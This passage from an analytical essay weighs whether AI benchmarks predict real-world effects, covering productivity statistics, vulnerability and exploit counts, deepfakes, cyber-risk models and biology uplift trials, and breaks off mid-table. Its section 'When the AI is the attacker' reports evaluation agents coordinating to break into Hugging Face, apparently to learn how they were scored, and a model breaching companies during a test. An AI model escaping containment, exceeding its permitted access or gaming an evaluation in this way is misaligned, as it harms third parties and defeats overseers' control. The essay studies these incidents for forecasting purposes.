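| Output per hour | End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026, per year | 2.3% |
| Output per hour | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Total factor productivity | 2023 | 1.6% |
| Total factor productivity | 2024 | 1.5% |
| Total factor productivity | 2025 | 0.8% |

Annual figures from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, show total factor productivity growth slowing while AI use was spreading. Growth might have slowed more without AI, but these figures are hard to read as the start of an AI boom. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent rise in labour productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting gains are likely later.

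Philip Luck proposes one such cause in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and from 2022 they let staffing shrink back, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Luck finds that growth in hours worked slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted where growth in hours slowed or where productivity growth sped up.

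Luck's industry data on productivity end in 2024, so they can't rule out an effect since then. But the broader pattern he describes has continued. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, above its usual 3%. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.6% and hours by only 0.2%. Luck also cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It rose by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

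Other industry data are more favourable. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) find that AI raises productivity in their main model, but the result is weaker under other assumptions about timing. The same model links AI to a shift toward younger workers, whereas US payroll records show young people's employment weakening in occupations exposed to AI. The national accounts don't list AI separately, so both studies have to infer its effect from differences between industries.

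In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years once adoption was widespread. In March 2026, it found "no meaningful relationship" between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). These two findings are compatible, since a use that saves 30% but makes up 1% of the economy's work would raise overall productivity by only about 0.3%.

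### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP even if it makes nobody more productive, because companies spend money to build it. Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy.

By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which don't count toward US GDP. This leaves about 0.3%, which matches the model's estimate of the total effect on GDP. AI has also pushed up share prices, and extra spending by shareholders who feel richer brings the total to about 0.6%. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that AI investment contributed less to growth in 2025 once they subtracted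 imports.

These are increases in the level of GDP, built up over about two years, and they could reverse. In Furman's model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the year after the building boom and the share gains both ended. A forecaster who predicted that AI would speed up growth by raising productivity could therefore be right about GDP even if the increase came from the building boom and share gains instead.

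Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation. He believes they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he had guessed that AI might have added a total of about 0.5 points to labour productivity since 2019, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. If that is right, AI has already produced most of the gain Acemoglu expected by 2034, but only about a third of what Aghion and Bunel's forecast would imply by now at a steady pace. The comparison is rough, because Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel forecast total factor productivity, while Furman gave an informal estimate of labour productivity.

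### Delayed gains or small ones?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. Growth in US labour productivity later rose, from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, then slowed to 1.0% in 2008–2017, according to Aghion and Bunel. Weak early statistics therefore don't prove that a technology is unimportant, though computers didn't raise growth permanently.

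One explanation for such delays is the productivity J-curve, in which statistics understate productivity growth while firms develop new methods and overstate it once the methods take effect. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, because the statistics count the five workers' hours but not the value of the new methods. When the five return to their old jobs, the new methods make everyone 10% more productive and output rises to 110. Measured productivity is then 16% above its low point, though the true gain is 10%.

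Furman thinks some firms are on the falling part of this curve. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some have hired people to explore AI without getting more output yet, most haven't used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical, telling Yicai that total factor productivity didn't drive the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that there had been no AI miracle.

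National statistics would be weak at first with either a J-curve or a small effect, so we can't tell from today's figures which is happening. We could find out from data inside firms. If there is a J-curve, firms that reorganised in 2023 should already be pulling ahead of similar firms that started in 2026, and Furman's 10% should grow each year. If the effect is small, the early adopters should still look much like the others. Well-run firms may adopt AI earlier, which would bias this comparison, so a company with many branches could provide a better test by reorganising them in random order.

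Researchers could also measure the hidden investment by asking how many hours staff spend learning AI and redesigning their work. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. If it rises from nothing to 1% of all hours, measured productivity falls by about 1% once, and staying at 1% doesn't lower growth again. Hidden investment would have to grow by about 0.7% of all hours each year to hide an annual gain of 0.68 percentage points, reaching about 2% after three years. Surveys should be able to detect that much time. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a forecast should say when the upturn will come, since otherwise no amount of weak data could count against the forecast.

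### When can anyone score these forecasts?

Karger and colleagues cite two other forecasts, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD. The table shows when each forecast can be fairly tested.

| Forecast | Predicted effect of AI | Earliest full test |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 points a year on US labour productivity growth | Ten years after widespread adoption |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year on total factor productivity growth | About 2034 |
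| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year on the same measure | About 2034 |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 points a year on labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries | Mid-2030s |
| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher | 2035 |

Dividing a ten-year gain by ten also overstates the gain to expect in the first few years. If the gain follows an S-shaped adoption curve with its midpoint in the fifth year, only about 4% of it might arrive in the first two years. For Aghion and Bunel's forecast, that would be less than 0.3% in total, too little to see in the national figures.

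Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon, a well-known sceptic about new technology, have a public $400 bet on how much US productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace (2025). Brynjolfsson bet on faster growth and is ahead so far. Productivity would have to shrink slightly between now and the end of 2029 for the decade's average growth to fall to 1.5%, the rate of the previous business cycle. But he could win even if AI contributed little, because the bet is about total productivity growth and much of the rise came before generative AI.

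The same problem will remain in 2034. Annual growth in total factor productivity between 2021 and 2025 ranged from −1.1% to 3.9%, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If growth varied as much in future years, and each year were independent of the others, a ten-year average would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, roughly the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. The pandemic made those years unusually volatile, but even with half the variation, testing the forecasts would still require an estimate of how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

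The inputs to these forecasts may be easier to score. Acemoglu's figures imply that by 2034 AI will affect tasks that make up 4.6% of output, while Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%. AI was already assisting over 3% of US work hours in 2024, and the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 8% by 2030 even if AI progress was slow. Hours of use aren't the same as a share of output, and some of that use may save no time. Still, Acemoglu's figure for how widely firms will use AI already looks too low. His overall forecast could turn out nearly right if each use saves less than he assumed.

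## Do tests of hacking and deception skills predict security incidents?

Hacking tests gave some warning that AI would find many more software flaws, but they are much less informative about how many of those flaws attackers will use or how much money people will lose. The best score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition tasks, reached 82% at the end of 2025, 20 points above the median forecast. In 2026 the number of newly recorded flaws doubled, while the number that attackers used rose by roughly 50%.

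A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that someone could use to break into or disrupt a system. Organisations record flaws in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Attackers exploit a flaw when they use it in a real attack. Each quantity in the table can change even if the one above it does not.

| Quantity | Earlier | Latest | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
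| Skill on hacking tests (best Cybench score) | 45% in late 2024 | 82% in late 2025 | Training on similar tasks |
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 in 2025 | 100,222 by 13 November 2026 | Changes in how organisations report flaws |
| Flaws exploited | 884 in 2025 | 1,363 by mid-November 2026 | Attackers' motives and costs, and how fast users install fixes |
| Successful attacks | No complete count | No complete count | Stolen passwords and tricks that need no software flaw |
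| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | $10.3 billion in 2022 | Nearly $21 billion in 2025 | The size of each theft, and how many victims report it |

The 2026 counts come from the security company VulnCheck, as reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tally was 97,664 a day later, so the exact total varies by source. VulnCheck (2026) also supplied the 2025 figure for exploited flaws.

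### Why did the number of recorded flaws double?

VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in recorded flaws to people searching for them with AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Microsoft also credits AI for the increase in flaws it fixes. A year ago it fixed about 100 a month, but in November 2026 it fixed 1,093 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). In October it fixed over 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

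Recording a flaw doesn't make software more dangerous, because the flaw was already there. Microsoft also announces most flaws in its products together with the fix. In October and November, attackers were already exploiting only one of the flaws it fixed each month. So the same rise in AI skill could lead to more attacks or fewer, depending on who finds the flaws first and how quickly users install the fixes.

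Some of the increase may have little to do with AI. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) warned that his projection depended on two changes in reporting, a campaign to add older GitHub security advisories to the list and a new VulnCheck pipeline for recording flaws. Published flaws are also a lagging indicator of AI's hacking ability, as Anthropic notes, because researchers by convention wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out.

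Recorded flaws are the quantity in the table most like a test score, but forecasters still missed by a wide margin. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, forecast a median of 59,427 new flaws for 2026, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). By mid-November the median was already about 40% too low. Its error was only about a fifth smaller than that of a no-change forecast, a smaller improvement than the median forecast for Cybench achieved. The range was more accurate, since the year would end at about 117,000, just inside the upper limit, if flaws kept appearing at August's rate.

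FIRST's method had worked well until then. SecurityBrief UK reports that FIRST's annual forecast for 2025 was off by 7.48%. The method extends past publication trends, so it could not anticipate a sudden change in how people find flaws. New data helped only a little. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes how FIRST's team raised its forecast to roughly 66,000 at mid-year. Gamblin, a member of that team, projected 5,499 flaws for August. Greig's *Google* (2026), an article for the security news outlet The Record, reports that Google counted 10,740.

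### Is a stable exploited share reassuring?

VulnCheck says that attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, about 1.4%. If that share really is constant, doubling the number of flaws also doubles the number exploited. For example, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws, and about 1,400 of 100,222.

The share of recorded flaws that are exploited has fallen over a longer period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In all of 2025, VulnCheck's 884 exploited flaws were about 1.8% of the flaws recorded. Because the share has fallen, the number of exploited flaws has risen by 54% since then rather than doubling, although the year still has several weeks left.

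Applying the 2025 share of recorded flaws that were exploited to FIRST's median forecast of recorded flaws would have given a prediction of about 1,090 exploited flaws for 2026, 20% below the mid-November count. This prediction looks more accurate than FIRST's forecast because it would have been too low on the number of recorded flaws and too high on the share exploited, and those errors partly cancel.

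Garrity concluded in July that AI's impact had been "real but modest". Recorded flaws had risen by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but exploited flaws had risen by only 10%. That conclusion may need revisiting, because VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws from January to June and 1,363 from January to mid-November. If both figures use the same definition, the monthly rate more than doubled after June, from about 80 to about 190. Some of the later entries may be for attacks earlier in the year, so the true acceleration is probably smaller.

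Delays make the share harder to interpret. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, always six months after publication. If 25,000 flaws are published in one half-year, 35,000 in the next and 65,000 in the third, attackers will exploit 500 flaws in the second period and 700 in the third. Dividing by the flaws published in the same periods gives 1.4% and then 1.1%. The share falls even though each flaw is as likely as before to be exploited. A delay like this may explain part of the fall in VulnCheck's share in the first half of 2026. The share has since held at about 1.4% while the number of recorded flaws kept climbing, which could mean that attackers are getting faster.

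Other evidence on speed is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but some of that drop may be because attackers had more new flaws to choose from. Garrity also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, no more than in 2024 or 2025.

The number of exploited flaws also depends on which ones are counted. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives 422 for 2025, less than half of the 884, because it includes only flaws published that year. Google's researchers used a still narrower count and found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total would rise by about two-thirds over the year. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability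 disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports growth of almost 100% from the same Google research, perhaps because the article compares the same months of each year. A forecast that exploitation would rise by 75% in 2026 could therefore be right or wrong depending on the source.

Flaws that AI finds don't seem to be especially useful to attackers. Of the 1,061 that Garrity could attribute to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%. But a defender's discovery can help attackers, as one of Google's examples shows. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week five more groups were using it. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mostly to work out attacks from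 published fixes, which is easier than finding flaws nobody knows about.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The software flaws that AI finds help defenders only if people check and fix them. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November its Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629. According to Anthropic, human review is the limiting step.

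VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the results a "staggering failure". That figure covers only the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, so dividing it by all 37,966 candidates makes the record look worse than it is. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's own figures and found that they supported only part of it. The fairest measure of repair progress is probably the share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed, which is still low at about 12%, although many of the reports are recent.

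VulnCheck's better argument is about quality. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic's 94% comes from a different process, in which security firms check the findings first, and it counts real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix. Scores on a benchmark that rewards every real bug could therefore rise while maintainers receive few bugs they consider worth fixing.

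Users then have to install the fixes. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's (2026) summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. If attackers are also getting faster, they are now more likely to exploit a flaw before users install the fix.

According to the same report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. If AI doubled the number of those breaches and changed nothing else, the total would rise by 31%. Attackers also have limits that a hacking test doesn't measure. If a ransomware gang already has access to more companies than its members can negotiate with, it gains little from another way in unless AI can also negotiate.

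### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Forecasts about deception also inferred AI's effects from what it could produce. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) could mislead voters on a large scale. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* cited AI and the coming elections when it ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. Like most of these warnings, the ranking gave no probability that a fake would change an election result, so nobody can properly score its accuracy.

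The technology was as capable as people had warned. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But reviews after that year's elections found much less deception than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had affected the results.

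Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide, which the magazine Wired collected. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out his messages. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a video editor or voice actor could have made similar content fairly cheaply without AI.

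Campaigns could already mislabel an old photograph or cut a video to change its meaning, and voters had far more false stories available than they had time to read, so the supply of false material was not the main limit on its influence. To change an election, a fake has to reach undecided voters, convince them, and do so in a close enough race. Making fakes easier to produce does little to meet any of these conditions. A test of how realistic AI's fakes are would have shown rapid progress in 2024 without predicting the fakes' effect on the vote.

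These reviews can't rule out that deepfakes changed some votes. They cover only fakes that someone noticed, and would miss most of those that circulated in private messages. Nobody can observe how each voter would have voted without the deepfakes. The reviews are good evidence against the strongest warnings, but weaker evidence that deepfakes had no influence.

They also don't tell us much about fraud. A political deepfake has to persuade thousands of people to have much effect, while a criminal who imitates a company's finance director needs to persuade only one employee. Talking to victims one at a time takes a lot of work, much of which AI can do. The supply of convincing deception may therefore limit fraud even though it didn't limit election propaganda.

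### Can a risk model turn scores into losses?

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) notes that no hacking benchmark linked a given score to a concrete danger, such as whether an AI model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. The non-profit SaferAI tried to supply such links in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), which describes nine models of different cyber risks.

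Each model breaks a risk down into factors. In a Delphi study, experts then estimate how those factors would change if attackers had an AI with a particular score on Cybench or on BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. Experts in a Delphi study typically give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. SaferAI also had language models act as experts. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range of estimates and combines the values into a total, producing a range of possible outcomes with probabilities.

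A risk model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes an average loss of $2 million. The expected loss is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $100 million a year. Suppose experts then judge that an AI with a certain score would raise the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to 30 and the success rate to 7%. The expected loss would rise to 60 × 30 × 0.07 × $2 million, or about $250 million a year.

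None of the three changes is larger than a factor of 1.5, but together they multiply the loss by 2.5. Errors multiply as well, so if the experts share a mistaken view of how useful AI is to criminals, and each of the three new values is off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the total will be off by a factor of 3.4. Running the simulation more times doesn't correct this error, because the simulation only combines what the experts believe.

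The weakest step is inferring the effect on attackers from a score. There is little data on how much more a criminal group achieves with an AI that scores 80% on Cybench than with one that scores 40%, so experts mostly have to guess. The benchmark also stops being useful as it saturates. The best score was already 82% a year ago, so further improvements in AI would soon have little room to raise the score used as input to the forecasting model.

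Another reason the number of attackers and their choice of targets are hard to estimate is that they depend on motives, profits and the chance of arrest. Experts will also overestimate losses if they assume that criminals have the newest AI but companies have last year's software, since Microsoft and others use the same kind of AI to find flaws before attackers do. The simulated experts may add less than they seem to, because language models learn from what human experts have published. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

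Supporters of this approach compare it to nuclear safety, where the US regulator also relies on expert estimates for rare accidents. This is a fair defence of using experts at all, but unlike reactor parts, attackers and defenders adapt when someone publishes a safety study.

Splitting the estimate into factors lets researchers check some of them long before they can check the total. For example, if experts predict that AI will halve the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw, VulnCheck's data could show within a year whether they were right. With only a single estimate of total losses, researchers would have no such clues about where it went wrong.

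### Forecasting cybercrime losses directly

Forecasters can also predict total losses directly, without forecasting each step in the chain. In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the cybercrime losses that victims would report to the FBI, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table compares the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with what losses would be if they kept growing at their 2022 to 2025 rate of about 27% a year.

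| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Growth at the 2022–2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The experts expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. But even their rapid-progress forecast of $70 billion implies that losses will grow more slowly than the recent 27% a year, so it doesn't clearly predict an AI-driven crime wave. They may be right to expect slower growth, because 27% a year can't continue forever and a trend based on two data points is a poor guide to the next six years.

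Within the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031, a third above their median. So even a forecaster who knew how fast AI would improve would still be quite unsure about losses, as was also true of the economists' forecasts of growth.

The 2026 forecasts are the first that anyone can check, but the result will be hard to interpret. AI's abilities in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026, so the $6 billion difference between the scenarios must reflect how fast the experts think AI is already improving in each. Losses of $31 billion would fit the rapid-progress scenario, but they could also have an unrelated cause, such as a few very large thefts.

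The FBI's measure also has a weakness, since it counts only losses that victims report. If victims reported 20% of losses one year and 30% the next, the total would rise by half even if actual losses stayed the same. Many respondents expected deception to drive future losses, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. Those losses could grow even if every software flaw were fixed, so the CVE count would not measure them.

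### When the AI is the attacker

All of these forecasts and models assume that a person decides to commit a crime and uses AI to help. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the attackers were instead OpenAI's own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In September, The Record reported that Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test.

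A model that starts from the number of criminal groups would assign zero probability to incidents like these, and they don't fit easily into counts of misuse either. The two known cases are also too few for a base rate, and outsiders don't know how many such evaluations companies run. To forecast the next incident, they would need to know that number, how often agents try to get out of the test environment, and how often the safeguards stop them. A hacking score helps estimate how often safeguards will work, because a more skilled agent is harder to contain, but it doesn't show whether an agent will try to get out.

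## Can capability tests be turned into forecasts of catastrophe?

A forecaster who predicts cybercrime losses can check her number against the FBI's a year later. Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way, because AI has not yet caused one. Tests of what AI can do, which seem a natural substitute, have so far done little to settle how likely a catastrophe is. AI passed a demanding virology test years before most experts expected, yet a later group of forecasters put the risk of a human-caused epidemic no higher than the experts had. Two groups of well-informed people largely agree about how capable AI will become, but one gives it a 20% chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 and the other gives it about 0.1%.

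### What can quiet years tell us?

Suppose one person thinks the annual risk of some catastrophe is 0.1% and another thinks it is 1%. An observer who finds both estimates equally plausible waits ten years, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. The chance of that is 0.999^10, or 99.0%, if the lower estimate is right, and 0.99^10, or 90.4%, if the higher one is. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies her odds in favor of the lower estimate by the ratio of these chances, which is only 1.09, so her confidence in it rises from 50% to 52%.

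| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if the annual risk is 0.1% | Chance if it is 1% | Confidence in the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 52% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 71% |
| 325 | 72.2% | 3.8% | 95% |

A catastrophe in any given year is ten times as likely under the 1% estimate as under the 0.1% estimate, so a single one would move the observer as far towards 1% as about 250 years without one would move her towards 0.1%.

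Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. AI changes every year, so a 2025 without a catastrophe is poor evidence about the models of 2030. The blogger titotal similarly argues, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI, while people are mostly worried about future systems.

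Most of the expected harm can come from events that nobody has seen. If a disaster that kills ten million people has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it kills 10,000 people a year on average, but there is about a 90% chance that a century passes without one. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small AI accidents and large ones. A year in which a precaution prevents a disaster also looks the same as a year with no danger.

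### A virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that linked test scores directly to the risk of an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached particular levels of ability.

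The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, which 57 virologists helped to write. Most respondents didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. On questions in their own specialities, o3 did better than 94% of virologists, according to an essay from METR (2026).

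The experts' two forecasts are consistent only if they thought AI was unlikely to pass the test soon. An expert who puts the risk at 1.5% if AI passes and 0.3% overall can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. When she learns that AI has passed, she should raise her forecast to 1.5%.

A later survey gives no sign that o3's result led forecasters to raise their estimates of the risk. Some months after the result, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median of 0.3% again, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents differed between the two surveys, and some may not have known about o3's score,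 so this is only weak evidence that the result didn't change people's estimates.

I suspect the experts in the first study pictured more than a high score. An AI that matches top virologists sounds like it could do much of their other work too, but o3 could not. Any forecast that depends on a benchmark has this problem, because people imagine the score along with the other changes they associate with it, and an AI may reach the score without those changes.

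### The trial with 153 novices

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it. The non-profit Active Site tested the second by measuring uplift, which is how much access to AI raises a person's success at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

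Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial produced too few successes to show whether AI made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. As a result, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

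The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore plausible, and a very large one for novices like these is unlikely.

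Models that outscored virologists may have helped so little partly because laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on work done entirely at a computer, where novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet and even some experts.

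But the models were also often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the AI had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, so the old result shouldn't reassure anyone about current models.

Before seeing the trial's results, forecasters predicted what share of people would complete all three core tasks. The table shows their median forecasts.

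| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, mainly because the virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. The virologists did better on the ratio of success with AI to success without it. Their ratio was 1.3, close to the 1.4 the researchers estimated across all the tasks. Even the ratio for all forecasters, 2.3, lies inside the trial's confidence interval. So the result is strong evidence against 27% of novices succeeding with AI, but much weaker evidence against AI doubling their chances.

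Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This shift was small compared with the original disagreement, in which a quarter of the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. But the range narrowed considerably once people had seen the result and each other's forecasts.

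Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold rise in beginners' success would therefore only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because someone would still have to want to cause an epidemic and overcome many other obstacles. The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those predictions, at least, can be scored if someone runs the trials.

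### Thresholds in place of forecasts

These questions are still unsettled when AI companies have to decide whether to release a model. Companies commonly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's risk ratings for its models work roughly this way. To apply a threshold, a company has to judge what its model can do, but not how many people would misuse it or how likely they would be to succeed.

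*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses human experts' scores as the threshold for concern. On one test of finding errors in biology protocols, experts scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 37.0%. O4-mini is therefore a concern and Gemini falls 1.4 points short, but a gap that small can hardly separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

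A capability threshold still relies on an unstated forecast. A company that sets the threshold at expert level is assuming that the risk is acceptable below that level and might not be above it. If the company never says what risk it had in mind, nobody can later show that it set the threshold in the wrong place.

Companies could once cite below-expert scores to help rule out danger, as one of the trial's researchers explains in the essay from METR. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the results can no longer clearly rule out danger, and the trial shows that high scores don't clearly establish it either.

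Trials could fill some of the gap, but they are slow. This one took four people over a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. Companies often have only days or weeks between training a model and releasing it. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies would still use for each new model. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards. It could add them later to a model it runs on its own computers, but not to one whose weights people have already downloaded. The essay also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent safeguards probably took months to develop.

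### Estimates for the whole century

The best-known long-run estimates come from the XPT, a 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the medians for AI. Here, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
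|---|---|---|
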